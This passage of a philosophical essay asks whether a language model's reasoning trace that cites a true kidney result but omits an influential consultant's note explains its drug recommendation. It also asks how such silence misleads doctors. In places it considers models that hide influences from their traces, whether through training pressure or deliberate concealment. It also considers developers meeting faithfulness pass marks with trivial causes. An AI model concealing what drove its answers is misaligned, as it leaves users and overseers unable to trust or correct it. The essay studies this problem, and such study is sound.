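The doctor needs a way to ask for the relevant information. Lewis points out that when only partial answers are available, people can indicate which part they want. They can ask for an explanation "in economic terms", for example, or ask why one thing happened rather than another. Someone who asks the second kind of question, a contrastive one, wants information about the causal history of what happened, but not information that would also have applied if the alternative had happened.

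Lewis's example is the question of why he visited Melbourne in 1979 rather than Oxford, Uppsala or Wellington. The answer is that Monash University, in Melbourne, invited him. It would have been wrong to answer that he likes places with good friends, good philosophy, cool weather and plenty of trains. That liking was also a cause of his visit, but it would equally have been a cause of his visiting any of the other cities.

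Emphasis can have the same effect. If someone asks why Lewis *flew* to Brisbane, his reasons for wanting to be there are irrelevant, because they would have been the same however he had travelled. The relevant fact is that he had too little time to go by train.

Suppose that drug B, like drug C, suits patients with poor kidneys. If the model had answered B, the kidney result would also have been one of the causes of that answer. The kidney result therefore can't explain why the model answered C rather than B, which leaves the note as the explanation. Trace 2 gives some of the causal history of answer C, but it doesn't explain why the model chose C over B.

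A different contrast reverses the result. Suppose another patient's prompt contains the same consultant's note but a normal kidney result, and the model doesn't answer C. If the doctor asks why the model chose C for the first patient but not for the second, the relevant difference is the kidney result, which trace 2 includes. Khalifa, a philosopher who defends contrastive accounts of explanation, similarly notes that explaining why Jane rather than John did well in chemistry is very different from explaining why Jane did well in chemistry rather than in biology.

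Choosing a contrast doesn't always narrow the explanation to a single cause. If neither the note nor the kidney result would have been a cause of answer A, then both help to explain why the model answered C rather than A. Trace 2 is a correct but partial answer to that question. Lipton says that a full account would have to deal with several differences at once, including ones that work against each other, but he leaves the problem open.

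### Lipton's objection to Lewis's version

Lipton agrees that contrasts matter but thinks Lewis's test for contrastive explanations is too easy to pass. As Lipton puts it, Lewis explains why E happened rather than F by citing a cause of E that would not have been a cause of F if F had happened.

Suppose Smith and Jones both have syphilis, but only Smith develops paresis, a disease of the brain that syphilis can cause. Smith's syphilis doesn't explain why he, rather than Jones, developed paresis. But it passes Lewis's test, because it caused Smith's paresis and would not have caused Jones's.

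The question about two patients with the same consultant's note has this form. The note in the first patient's prompt would not have caused the model to answer C for the second patient, because that was a separate run. Lewis's test would therefore accept the note as explaining why the two answers differ, even though both prompts contained it.

Lipton instead looks for an actual difference. On his account, an explanation cites a cause of what happened and the absence of a corresponding event in the other case. The abnormal kidney result therefore explains the difference and the note does not, because the second prompt contains a corresponding note but no abnormal kidney result.

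The objection also applies when the two outcomes could not both have happened. Suppose both Monash and Oxford had invited Lewis. Monash's invitation would no longer explain why he went there rather than to Oxford, but it would still pass his test, because it would not have been a cause of his going to Oxford. Similarly, if a second consultant's note had recommended drug B, the first note wouldn't by itself explain why the model answered C rather than B.

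Lipton considers amending Lewis's test so that it compares kinds of cause instead of individual causes. That would solve the problem of the two invitations but create another. If Lewis only goes where he is invited, some invitation would have been a cause of his going to Oxford. The amended test would therefore reject the Monash invitation even if Oxford had never invited him.

Language models are well suited to the search for an actual difference. Lipton compares this search to John Stuart Mill's method of difference, which finds a cause by comparing two cases that share every possible cause but one. He thinks we would ideally compare a case with itself, as it would have been if the effect had not happened. We can't observe that, so we use a similar case instead, as when Jones serves as a rough substitute for a healthy Smith. Researchers can get much closer to the ideal with a language model,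 because they can run the same model on the same prompt with only the note removed.

Lipton also finds a conflict between two parts of Lewis's philosophy. To decide whether his liking for good company would have been a cause of a visit to Oxford, Lewis has to reason backward from the visit to what would have led up to it. But his usual way of evaluating such claims rules out this backtracking and keeps the past almost exactly as it was. By that method, Lewis would have made all his preparations for Melbourne and then somehow found himself in Oxford. It is hard to see why his liking for good company would have been a cause of that visit when the invitation from Monash would not.

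Lipton concludes that we should sometimes let the past vary, and that one purpose of a contrast is to limit that variation. If we ask why there is a famine in India rather than in other countries that also had a drought, we keep the drought fixed and look for other differences. With a language model, however, it is normal for a different answer to follow the same past, because the software only has to draw a different token.

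### What if the answer was a matter of chance?

On the original prompt, the model answers C 85% of the time and another drug 15% of the time. Lewis holds that we can explain why a chance event happened, because even chance events have causes. But he thinks we can't explain why it happened rather than the alternative, however probable it was, because the causal history would have been the same either way.

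If this applied to every sampled answer, "Why C rather than B?" would have no positive answer, and we could not use contrastive questions to expose the note. But Lewis's claim seems too strong by his own definition of a cause. Answer C depends on the note because C would have been much less probable without it. B presumably would not have depended on it, since a note that favours C probably makes B less likely. So the note is part of C's causal history but would not have been part of B's, unless it would have contributed to B indirectly through the trace. The model would have read the same prompt in both cases, but a causal history includes only those earlier events that were causes.

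The note explains why C was the probable answer. But because every run had the same note, it doesn't explain why this run was one of the 85% that ended in C rather than one of the 15% that did not.

The trace may explain part of that difference, since two runs on the same prompt can diverge early. Suppose runs whose traces focus on the kidney result nearly always end in C, while runs whose traces compare side effects often end in B. If the text itself causes this difference, it helps explain why a particular run ended in C rather than B. It does not explain why the two traces diverged.

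Software usually gets its random numbers from a deterministic algorithm. When it does, a run that ends in C always differs from one that ends in B because the algorithm produced different numbers. Citing that difference correctly answers the contrastive question, but the doctor could do nothing with the answer.

A better question is why the model answers C 85% of the time with this prompt but only 10% of the time without the note. The note explains the difference, whichever answer was sampled on any one run. This is a contrast between probabilities, and Khalifa cites work by the philosopher Christopher Hitchcock as evidence that contrasts are also useful in probabilistic explanation. But the question is about many runs, so one trace can't answer it. If a trace mentioned the note, the doctor would at least know what to test.

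### Questions a reader may not think to ask

Contrastive questions reveal what trace 2 leaves out only if someone asks the right one. *Contrastive Explanation* (2018), which applies this philosophical work to AI, describes the alternative in the question as a "window" into the questioner's mental model, because the alternative shows what the person expected and therefore what they do not know. This helps an explainer who can respond, but people form their expectations from what they already know, so they may not know which question to ask.

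Suppose a colleague who hasn't seen the prompt reads trace 2 and wonders why the model chose C rather than A. The kidney result may be a correct but partial answer to that question. The colleague would have no obvious reason to ask about B or to suspect that a consultant was involved.

Lipton points out that people can ask better questions than they realize. A contrast holds fixed everything the two cases share, including similarities the questioner hasn't noticed. So when the colleague asks "Why C rather than B?", they could be asking about the note's influence without knowing about it. But to see that trace 2 doesn't answer this question, the colleague would need to know that B suits patients with poor kidneys just as well, which a kidney specialist might know but a junior doctor might not.

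The model also wrote trace 2 before anyone asked a contrastive question, so it can't be an answer to one. The colleague could ask the model afterwards, but the reply would be new text with its own causes, and it could also leave out the note. Someone with access to the full prompt could remove one part at a time and discover the note's effect without having suspected it, but this can't be done with the trace alone.

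### Where the objection fails and where it succeeds

The objection fails against Lewis because premise 1 is ambiguous. If "explains" means "gives some explanatory information", Lewis accepts the premise and can accept the conclusion too, since he never proposed his test as a measure of how good an explanation is, let alone of faithfulness. If "explains" means "explains well enough", the premise would commit him to approving of trace 2, but he rejects the premise. His list of faults in explanations would make no sense if any true causal information were good enough.

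Premise 3 needs only a small correction. The note is decisive for someone who asks why the model answered C rather than B, and trace 2 does hide it from them.

Some philosophers prefer a definition of explanation that excludes very weak cases. Strevens, in *Depth: An Account of Scientific Explanation*, requires enough causal information to make the event at least highly probable. Lewis's broader use of the word is not a mistake, but it is easy to misread, because "the trace explains the answer" sounds like an endorsement.

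The objection does succeed against anyone who uses Lewis's threshold as a pass mark for traces. Zaman and Srivastava's unlearning test comes close to this, since one successful step is enough for a whole trace to pass. That is reasonable for their purpose, but if a hospital used the same rule to decide which traces its doctors could rely on, it might approve trace 2 and the mixed trace. A developer could also meet such a pass mark without making the traces more useful, by training the model to start each one with a true but trivial cause, such as the list of drugs it had to choose from.

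## How can a trace that says nothing false mislead its reader?

Read literally, trace 2 means only that the kidney result helped to cause answer C, which leaves open whether the note did too. But the doctor may assume that the trace includes every cause worth naming, and so wrongly conclude that the kidney result acted alone. That conclusion doesn't follow from the trace's true statement without the doctor's added assumption.

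### What hearers infer from silence

The philosopher Paul Grice described assumptions like this as maxims that people expect each other to follow in conversation. The maxim of quantity is to give as much information as the conversation needs, and the maxim of relation is to be relevant. Someone who asks which of Tom's parents are coming to dinner, and hears "his mother", will conclude that his father isn't coming. But the speaker didn't say that, and could add "and his father" without taking anything back.

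The maxim of relation leads a doctor reading trace 2 to take a mention of the kidney result to mean that it influenced the answer. The maxim of quantity leads the doctor to take the absence of the note to mean that the note didn't influence it. *The Quantity‐Competence Presumption*, a paper on how children judge what speakers know, says that several theories of communication share Grice's prediction that listeners will assume speakers are informative enough and interpret them accordingly.

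The second inference also requires the speaker to know the facts. If the speaker has talked only to Tom's mother, the answer "his mother" is not evidence about his father.

Readers infer that an omitted cause was absent only if they would expect the trace to mention it. Nobody would conclude from trace 2 that the model had no training, for example. A trace is therefore most likely to mislead readers when it omits a cause they would care about.

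In experiments by Kirfel, Icard and Gerstenberg (2022), reported in *Inference from explanation*, people learned more from an explanation than it stated by drawing inferences from the speaker's choice of cause. When participants knew how the possible causes combined, they inferred whether the cited cause was normal, either statistically or by some rule. When they knew whether it was normal, they inferred how the causes combined.

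A reader who hasn't seen the prompt can't wonder about the note in particular, but a selective trace may still discourage them from looking for other causes. *Teaching in hunter–gatherer infancy* summarizes research by Bonawitz and colleagues that found a similar effect in children. When a teacher demonstrated one of a toy's several functions, children focused almost entirely on that function, while children who saw no demonstration were more likely to discover the others. *Pedagogy Does Not Necessarily Constrain Exploration* found that instruction narrowed preschoolers' exploration only when it came with a demonstration. Whether traces have this effect on adults is an open question.

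### Half-truths and paltering

A half-truth is a true statement that misleads because of what it leaves out. Philosophers disagree about whether leaving something out can be a lie. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* discusses a common condition that a liar must make a statement, which would mean that so-called lies of omission are not lies. The handbook chapter *Lying and Omissions* allows that silence can be a lie where people would take it as a communication. It also argues that half-truths can be as misleading and dangerous as outright lies.

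Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2017) study a closely related practice in *Artful Paltering*. They define paltering as actively using true statements to give a misleading impression, and distinguish it from lying by omission, which is passively failing to give relevant information. Trace 2 looks more like paltering, because it gives a true reason where the reader wants to know why the model chose C.

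Rogers and colleagues ran two pilot studies and six experiments. According to Time magazine, these had more than 1,750 participants, and over half of the business executives in one study admitted to paltering. Alex Fradera's article on the research for the British Psychological Society describes a negotiation in which a buyer concealed commercial plans and a large budget. Once participants learned the truth, they judged paltering as harshly as lying and were reluctant to do business with a buyer who had done either. So people who learn they were misled may give little credit for the literal truth of what they heard.

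These people resented a person who had meant to mislead them. A trace can mislead, by leaving a reasonable reader with a false belief, without anyone intending it to. The doctor's belief about the note would be just as wrong with or without that intent.

### The holiday tan

*A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard, 2025) gives a mathematical account of how listeners draw such conclusions. In its first example, Alice comes back from a work trip with a tan. Her friend Bob asks why, and she says, "I was just in Rome!"

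The example has three possible causes. Let R be 1 if Alice was in Rome, S be 1 if it was sunny there, and T be 1 if she went to a tanning salon, with each being 0 otherwise. Whether she is tanned, E, is given by

$$E = \max(T, \min(R, S)).$$

In other words, she is tanned if she went to the salon, or if she was in Rome and it was sunny. Bob knows this rule and can see the tan, but he doesn't know which of the causes were present. Five combinations would produce a tan:

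| In Rome? | Sunny in Rome? | Tanning salon? | Was being in Rome a cause? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Yes | No |
| Yes | No | Yes | No |
| No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

In the last row, Harding and colleagues count both Rome and the salon as causes, although either would have been enough.

They first imagine a "literal listener", who rules out only the situations in which the speaker's statement is false. Alice's answer leaves this listener with the situations in the last two rows. As a literal listener, Bob learns that it was sunny in Rome, which Alice didn't say, but not whether she also went to a salon. If he started out thinking all five situations were equally likely, he now thinks there is a 50% chance that she did.

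A "pragmatic listener" also considers why Alice chose that answer. If the salon had helped, she might have mentioned it, so Bob may conclude that she probably didn't go. Harding and colleagues note that this conclusion doesn't follow logically from her words but can be reasonable given how conversation works.

### When leaving out a cause is helpful, and when it is harmful

To predict what a speaker will say, *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* assumes that the listener has a decision to make. The usefulness U(s) of a statement s is how well the literal listener can be expected to do after hearing it. The probability that the speaker chooses s is then

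$$P(s) \propto \exp\big(\beta\,[\,U(s) - \mathrm{Cost}(s)\,]\big),$$

where ∝ means "is proportional to". The cost covers the effort of producing and understanding the statement, and a higher β means that the speaker more reliably chooses the best one.

On this account, it is often right to omit a cause. Suppose a thatched house burns down during a drought, and the fire needed both the thatch and the drought. Bob, who lives nearby, wants to know whether to replace his own thatched roof. "Because of the thatch" and "because of the drought" rule out equally many of the possibilities he is considering, but only the first helps him decide. Once he knows about the thatch, learning about the drought wouldn't change his decision.

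In another example, Bob arrives late to meet Charlie, who is cross. Bob knows that his lateness is one cause, but wonders whether his forgetting Charlie's birthday is another. Alice has time to mention only one cause, and says, "because you were late". Bob already knew that, but the answer still helps him because Alice would have mentioned the birthday if it had mattered. He can therefore apologize just for being late.

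Trace 2 can affect a doctor in the same way. Suppose the doctor already knows that the kidney result was a cause and thinks there is a 50% chance that the note was also a cause. The doctor must decide whether to treat answer C as an independent second opinion. The right decision is worth 1 and the wrong one −1. Without any explanation, the doctor can only guess, so the expected value is 0.

A literal reader learns nothing new from trace 2, so the value stays at 0. But a pragmatic reader assumes that a knowledgeable and helpful writer would have mentioned the note if it had mattered, so they conclude that it didn't and treat the answer as independent. Since the note did matter, the value is −1.

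Harding and colleagues score an explanation by how much better the pragmatic listener does with it than without it. Trace 2 scores −1 − 0 = −1, so the listener would have done better with no explanation. All of the harm comes from what the reader infers from what the trace leaves out, because a reader who took trace 2 literally would have lost nothing.

### How much does silence show?

In practice, a reader can't be sure that a model would mention every important influence. Suppose that the reader again thinks it 50% likely that the note swayed the model, and that a trace never cites a note that had no influence. Let m be the rate at which traces cite notes that did have an influence. If the trace doesn't mention the note, the probability that the note swayed the model is

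$$\frac{0.5(1-m)}{0.5(1-m)+0.5} = \frac{1-m}{2-m}.$$

Suppose a note is influential in 100 of 200 cases. If m is 0.9, the traces mention the note in 90 of those 100 cases and omit it in the other 10. They also omit it in the 100 cases where it had no influence. The note therefore mattered in 10 of the 110 cases where the trace omits it, or 9%. If m is 0.25, it mattered in 75 of 175, or 43%.

A silent trace misleads a reader who assumes that the disclosure rate m is 0.9 when it is actually 0.25. This reader expects the note to have influenced about one in eleven silent traces, when it actually influenced three in seven. A reader who knows that m is 0.25 isn't misled, because silence barely changes the original estimate of 50%. Both rates are realistic, since measured disclosure rates have ranged from about 25% to about 90% in tests of different models.

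The size of the error also depends on what the reader believed before seeing the trace:

| Probability of influence before reading | After silence, if m = 0.9 | After silence, if m = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.16 |
| 0.50 | 0.09 | 0.43 |
| 0.80 | 0.29 | 0.75 |

A reader who initially thought it 80% likely that the note mattered would drop that suspicion if they assumed the higher rate, even though they should still think it 75% likely.

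The assumption that traces never cite an uninfluential note makes silence look more informative than it may be. Let f be the rate at which they do cite one. Starting from 50%, silence then leaves a probability of

$$\frac{1-m}{(1-m)+(1-f)}.$$

If m and f are equal, the probability stays at 50%. If f is higher than m, silence should make the reader more suspicious. For example, a model might cite the consultant as one more supporting opinion in 60% of the cases where the note made no difference, but in only 25% of those where it did. Silence would then raise the probability that the note swayed the model to 65%.

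### Is it fair to expect this of a model?

Grice's maxims describe what people expect of a cooperative speaker. A model may write its trace without any intention to inform a reader, especially if its training rewarded only the final answer. If so, the reader lacks the usual reason to assume that the trace leaves out nothing important.

Silence can still be evidence without any intention behind it. A quiet smoke alarm is good evidence that there is no fire, if the alarm normally goes off when there is one. The calculation above likewise needs only the rates m and f. It works whether the model mentions influential notes to be helpful or because it learned the pattern from human writing, in which people usually mention what matters.

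A reader can't assume that m is high just because the text reads like a person's. If the model can't detect a certain influence, m for that influence may be close to zero, and a reader can then infer almost nothing from its absence from the trace.

People adjust their inferences to the speaker, at least in simple tasks. Someone who hears "the tall glass" normally expects a shorter glass nearby, since "tall" would otherwise be unnecessary. *A model of rational interlocutors* (2026) reviews experiments in which listeners stopped making this inference when they didn't believe the speaker had chosen the adjective for a reason. In one experiment, they stopped because the speaker used too many or too few adjectives and called objects by the wrong names, even though nobody had told them anything about the speaker.

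But those listeners could see the objects, so they could tell when the speaker had described them badly. A doctor who reads trace 2 usually has no way to discover that the note mattered. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) studied a game in which one player had private information and could choose whether to share it with another. The first player tended to share favourable information and withhold the rest. Many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback, which readers of traces rarely get.

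An organization that displays a model's trace can be a speaker in Grice's sense, even if the model is not. If a hospital's software shows trace 2 under the heading "Why the model recommends drug C", the hospital invites doctors to treat it as an adequate explanation. We can then fairly expect the hospital to know how often such traces leave out important influences, even if blaming the model makes no sense.

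### Brevity, ignorance and concealment

Harding and colleagues assume that the speaker knows all the relevant causes and wants only to help the listener. They leave speakers who lack knowledge or have other aims to future work. But their account suggests that a cause might be missing from a trace because mentioning it took too much effort, the language model couldn't report it, or something other than helpfulness shaped the text.

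Even a helpful speaker may omit a cause to save effort. If two flatmates drank Bob's milk, Alice might name only one because naming both takes longer, although Bob wants to confront everyone responsible. A listener who knows that she is being brief can't infer that the other flatmate is innocent. Similarly, a reader who knows that a trace is heavily compressed should infer less from what it omits. But brevity doesn't seem to explain the omissions in Chen and colleagues' hint tests.

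Sometimes the compression happens after the model has finished. *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025) used reasoning from Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model. The experimenters found this reasoning too long to show to participants, so they used a prompt to turn it into a short narrative that gave three reasons in favour of the decision and sounded as though the writer were working things out in the moment. A text like this could easily omit an influence that was in the original trace and still read like a record of the whole process.

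A longer trace wouldn't help, however, if the model can't identify what influenced it. Claude 3.5 Haiku misreported how it added two numbers, and a model may similarly be unable to report that a consultant's note influenced it.

Training can also discourage a model from mentioning certain causes. If reviewers give lower scores to traces that admit deferring to a senior doctor, training may make the model admit this less often without making it defer less often. This could happen without the model intending to hide anything. If a model does write its traces to avoid detection, "concealment" is the right word.

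In all these cases, the reader of trace 2 can come to believe falsely that the note had no influence. A different mistake leads to that belief in each case, about how much the trace includes, what the model can report, or what shaped the text.

The cases also differ in which causes tend to go missing. Sensible compression drops the least important causes first, so readers lose little. The causes left out through ignorance have no particular connection with what readers need. Training pressure and concealment are more dangerous because they can remove the causes that readers would object to.

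Even an accurate average can mislead. Suppose that 90 of every 100 influences on a model are ordinary medical facts, which its traces mention 95% of the time, and the other 10 are senior colleagues' opinions, which its traces mention 25% of the time. Overall, the traces mention 88% of influences. If a trace didn't mention the consultant's note, a doctor who applied this average would put the chance that the note influenced the model at 11%, when the correct figure is still 43%.

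### Do readers notice omissions?

*Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025) tested how people react to flawed reasoning. Each of 800 participants saw a picture and a description of a social situation, a model's verdict on whether the situation was morally acceptable, and the reasoning for it. Some of the reasoning was sound. In the rest, the researchers had removed an important premise or step, added a contradiction, or invented a detail. Participants said whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error, then rated their agreement with the verdict and their trust in the system from 1 to 7.

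| Reasoning | Participants who reported an error | Average agreement | Average trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5% | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Something omitted | 39.4% | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 3.38 | 2.22 |

Omissions were the hardest flaw to notice and reduced trust the least. Some of the 39.4% who reported an error were probably guessing, since 15.5% of participants reported errors in sound reasoning. In 27.5% of the cases with an omission, the participant missed it and still rated their agreement or trust at 5 or higher. This happened in 14.5% of cases with contradictions and 13.0% of cases with invented details. Across all the flawed reasoning, participants who missed the error gave an average trust rating of 3.12, close to the 3.23 for sound reasoning, while those who noticed it gave 1.99.

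This doesn't prove that missing an error causes trust, because people who already agree with a verdict may look less carefully for mistakes. The question may also have discouraged participants from reporting omissions, since a missing premise isn't obviously a "factual or logical error". Park and colleagues add that some participants may have thought the missing steps too obvious to state.

The experiment also removed only parts of an argument, and a careful reader can notice a missing premise. Trace 2 omits a cause of the answer, and its argument may have no gap, because the kidney result could be a good reason to prescribe C. Omissions like that should be even harder to notice, but Park and colleagues didn't test them.

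Asking another model to check the reasoning helps only partly. Park and colleagues gave the same task to six models that can process images, which detected between 30% and 68% of the omissions. When the researchers told a model to look specifically for omissions, it found 90% of them but also reported errors in half of the sound reasoning. Like the human participants, a model that sees only trace 2 has no information about the note.

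The user study by Palod and colleagues measured something closer to reliance, though it didn't test omissions directly. Participants judged whether a model's answers to hard science and maths problems were right. With no explanation, they accepted 60.4% of the right answers and 54.2% of the wrong ones. Participants who saw the reasoning trace accepted more of the right answers (75.0%) but about the same share of the wrong ones (54.0%).

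Another group saw arguments both for and against each answer. They accepted 67.7% of the right answers and 46.9% of the wrong ones, which suggests people may judge better when they also see what a one-sided explanation leaves out. But each group had only 25 people, who judged four wrong answers each, so the fall in acceptance of wrong answers from 54.2% to 46.9% could easily be due to chance.

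## Do stricter accounts of explanation handle omission better?

Lewis counts any true information about an event's causes as explanatory, so his definition cannot exclude trace 2. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Explanation*, most models of explanation assume that claims can be true, accurate and well supported without explaining anything. A stricter definition might therefore reject a trace that leaves out the consultant's note, regardless of who reads it.

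### Answering what-if questions

In a passage Skow quotes, the philosopher James Woodward says causal explanations give "information that is potentially relevant to manipulation and control". On his account, they must answer at least some questions about how things would have gone under different conditions. "The ground is wet because it rained" does this, because it implies that the ground would have been different without the rain. "The window broke because there are no ghosts" passes Lewis's test but fails Woodward's, since it gives no information about how to prevent the breakage or bring it about sooner.

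Trace 1 passes because a reader can learn from it that C would have been much less likely without the note or with a normal kidney result. Trace 2 also passes because what it implies about the kidney result is correct. Trace 3 fails because it implies that the patient's age made the difference, when a different age would have lowered the probability of C only to 0.84.

So Woodward's theory doesn't exclude trace 2 either. Under this theory, an explanation has to answer some what-if questions, and trace 2 answers one. The theory also admits some of the trivial truths that were a problem for Lewis's account. For example, "C was one of the options" qualifies because removing that option would stop the model from answering C.

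The theory does suggest a way to measure what a trace leaves out, by asking what-if questions of someone who has read only the trace. The drug case has three: what if there had been no note, a normal kidney result, or a different age? If readers assume that anything the trace doesn't cite made no difference, a reader of trace 1 would get all three right, a reader of trace 2 would be wrong only about the note, and a reader of trace 3 would get all three wrong. These scores depend on which questions the tester includes, and a long list of questions about medical facts would make trace 2 look nearly perfect.

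Skow objects that the theory can also be too strict. Suppose someone breaks a window with a bat, while hidden confederates wait to break it at the same moment and in the same way if he doesn't. "It broke because he hit it with a bat" is surely a true causal explanation, but it doesn't identify any way to have prevented the breakage. A model could have similar backups. If a prompt gave the kidney result in a lab report and again in a letter, the model might use the report but fall back on the letter if someone changed the report. A trace that cited the report would then name a real cause and still fail the test.

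### Some of the causes and nothing but the causes

Humphreys's account in *Scientific Explanation* seems well suited to partial traces. He begins with doctors who noticed clusters of rare illnesses in young men in 1981. The later discovery of the retroviruses that cause AIDS explained those illnesses, although nobody claimed to have found every factor that raised or lowered a patient's risk.

Humphreys proposes a standard form for such explanations:

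$$Y \text{ occurred because of } \Phi, \text{ despite } \Psi.$$

Φ is a list of contributing causes, which raised the chance of Y, and Ψ is a list of counteracting causes, which lowered it. Φ must contain at least one cause, but Ψ can be empty. For example, untreated bubonic plague kills 50 to 90 per cent of the people who catch it, and antibiotics reduce this to between 5 and 10 per cent. If Albert catches plague, takes an antibiotic and dies, he died because of the infection, despite the antibiotic. It would be absurd to say he died because of both.

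An explanation in this form can be true without being complete. Humphreys borrows a distinction from English law and asks for the truth and nothing but the truth, but not the whole truth. An explanation that names something that wasn't a cause is therefore false. For example, salt dissolves in warm water whether or not someone has put a hex on it, so "it dissolved because it was hexed salt in warm water" is false as a causal explanation, even though the warm water was a cause.

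By this standard, trace 1 is true, trace 2 is true but incomplete, and trace 3 is false. The mixed trace, which cites the kidney result and the age, is false for the same reason as the explanation about hexed salt.

Humphreys tolerates omissions because he thinks a stricter requirement would be hopeless to meet. Hempel, Railton and others held that the explanation of a chance event must state how probable the event was. Humphreys imagines a heavy smoker who dies of lung cancer. Cosmic radiation from Alpha Centauri, a trait inherited from a great-great-grandfather and particles from a smokestack in Salem, Oregon, all slightly affected the probability of his death. Anyone who leaves out one of these factors will get the probability wrong, and so will give a false explanation. This requirement would exclude trace 2, but also almost every other explanation.

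He is even more lenient about omitting counteracting causes, which he doesn't count as part of the explanation proper, though they show whether anything worked against the contributing causes. He adds in a footnote that a full understanding of the event requires them. Suppose a different prompt warned that the patient was taking a medicine that reacts badly with drug C, and the model still answered C because of the kidney result. A trace that cited only the kidney result would omit nothing from the explanation proper. But the doctor would urgently need to know that the model had seen the warning and chosen C anyway.

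Humphreys does say that adding causes of either kind makes an explanation better, so trace 1 is better than trace 2. But this only works when one explanation includes everything in the other, so we can't use it to judge whether a trace that cited only the note would be better or worse than trace 2. And adding a trivial cause to trace 2 would count as an improvement, just as adding the note would.

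Another problem with his account is that it sets no minimum size for a cause, so it counts even the radiation from Alpha Centauri as one. In the drug case, changing the patient's age lowered the probability of C by 0.01. If that difference is noise, trace 3 is false, but if it is a real and stable effect, age was a contributing cause and trace 3 is true but incomplete, which seems far too lenient. To find out, we would need more than 10,000 runs on each version of the prompt if we want the difference to be at least twice its standard error. Lewis avoids this problem by requiring that the event would have been very much less probable without the cause.

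The other drawback comes from Humphreys's requirement that a cause must have its effect whatever the other circumstances. The example doesn't specify how often the model answers C when there is no note and the kidney result is normal. Suppose the figure is 0.02. Then an abnormal result makes C more probable with or without the note, and trace 2 is true. But suppose it is 0.10, the same as when there is no note and the result is abnormal. Then the abnormal result has no effect by itself, the real cause is its combination with the note, and Humphreys would have to say that trace 2 misidentifies the cause. So we may not be able to tell whether trace 2 is true without testing the effect of the note, which it leaves out.

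### Enough to make the answer probable

Strevens's account, which requires an explanation to make the event at least highly probable, comes closer to ruling out trace 2. It uses subtraction to identify the factors that made a difference. We start with a description of the causes that is full enough to guarantee the event or make it highly probable. We then keep removing factors, or describing them less specifically, for as long as the description still guarantees the event or makes it highly probable. The factors we can't remove made a difference, and the explanation should cite only those.

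Taking a factor out means leaving it unspecified, not supposing it absent. Suppose we require C to have a probability of at least 0.80. With the age, the kidney result and the note all specified, the probability is 0.85. If we leave open which of the two ages the patient is, it is still at least 0.84, so the age can go. But it could be as low as 0.10 if we leave open whether there was a note, and as low as 0.30 if we leave open the kidney result, so both of these must stay.

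Trace 1 satisfies this account. Trace 2 fails because the kidney result alone doesn't make C highly probable, and trace 3 fails because it cites a factor we could remove. On this account, unlike those of Lewis, Woodward and Humphreys, an explanation can't leave out the note.

However, the verdict depends on the required probability. At 0.25, we could also remove the kidney result, and the note alone would be the explanation. At 0.90, even the full description would fall short, so answer C would have no explanation. Read strictly, a requirement of high probability also leaves the model's improbable answers unexplained, and people may most want to understand those.

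A bigger difficulty is that the model's training and the list of drugs it had to choose from also made a difference, along with the note and the kidney result. To keep explanations to a reasonable length, we have to take some facts as given. But if we take the note as given, the kidney result is enough to bring the probability of C up to 0.85, and trace 2 passes. A hospital that puts a consultant's note in every prompt might naturally treat the note as background, but a doctor who wants an independent opinion wouldn't.

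### Letting the question set the standard

This kind of choice is built into the theory of Van Fraassen (1980), in *The Pragmatic Theory of Explanation*. He holds that an explanation is an answer to a why-question, and that a why-question has three parts:

$$Q = \langle P_k, X, R \rangle.$$

P_k is the topic, the fact someone is asking about. X is the contrast class, which contains the topic and its alternatives. R is the relevance relation, which determines what sort of thing counts as an answer.

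Suppose you ask van Fraassen why he got up at seven. If you want to know what led up to it, he can say "because the milkman woke me". If you want a motive, the noise isn't an answer, and he might say that he had no real reason and got up from habit. The two questions have the same topic and differ only in their relevance relation. Van Fraassen thinks that "because" signals only that what follows is relevant in this sense, so it doesn't have to introduce a cause.

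The verdicts on the three traces therefore vary with what the reader is asking for:

| What the reader is asking for | Trace 1 | Trace 2 | Trace 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical facts in favour of C | Answers | Answers | Answers |
| Things in the prompt that led the model to C | Answers | Answers | Does not answer |
| Other people's opinions that led the model to C | Answers | Does not answer | Does not answer |

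Something can count as an answer and still be a poor one. Van Fraassen grades answers by how likely they are to be true, how strongly they favour the topic over the alternatives, and how they compare with other possible answers. If drug B also suits patients with poor kidneys, the kidney result does little to favour C over B, so trace 2 is a poor answer for anyone whose contrast class includes B.

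To compare answers, van Fraassen borrows the idea that one fact can "screen off" another. He describes a university that admitted a smaller share of women than men, but only because women tended to apply to departments with lower admission rates. If Janet applied to study history and was rejected, her choice of department makes her being a woman irrelevant. The kidney result might screen off age in the drug case. If older patients tend to have worse kidneys, age could predict answer C across many prompts but add almost nothing once you know the kidney result. The note doesn't screen off the kidney result, because with the note in the prompt, the probability of C still rises from 0.30 to 0.85 when the kidney result is abnormal.

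Kitcher and Salmon (1987), in *Van Fraassen on Explanation*, object that van Fraassen's theory lets anything explain anything, because it puts no limits on the relevance relation R. Lloyd and Anderson (1993), in *Empiricism, Objectivity, and Explanation*, describe Kitcher and Salmon's main example. Someone asks why John F. Kennedy died on 22 November 1963 rather than on another day that year, and wants an answer in terms of the influence of the stars. Under the theory, a true description of where the stars and planets were would then explain why he died that day.

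Lloyd and Anderson reply that Kitcher and Salmon have misread the theory. Van Fraassen says that context selects only from the factors that accepted science treats as relevant, so he would reject the astrological question instead of answering it. Cani (2016), in *The Pragmatics of explanation*, also argues that the objection misunderstands the role of context. Kitcher and Salmon think that any constraint strong enough to help would force van Fraassen to recognize objective virtues in theories, which he doesn't want to do. That is a problem for his wider philosophy of science, but it needn't worry someone who only wants to assess traces.

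The reply seems right about van Fraassen, but it helps less with language models, because there is no settled science of which features of a prompt can sway a model's answer. Lloyd and Anderson accept that people with no scientific grounds for ruling out the influence of the stars shouldn't reject the question about Kennedy. A doctor with no grounds for ruling out the influence of the patient's age would be in the same position with trace 3.

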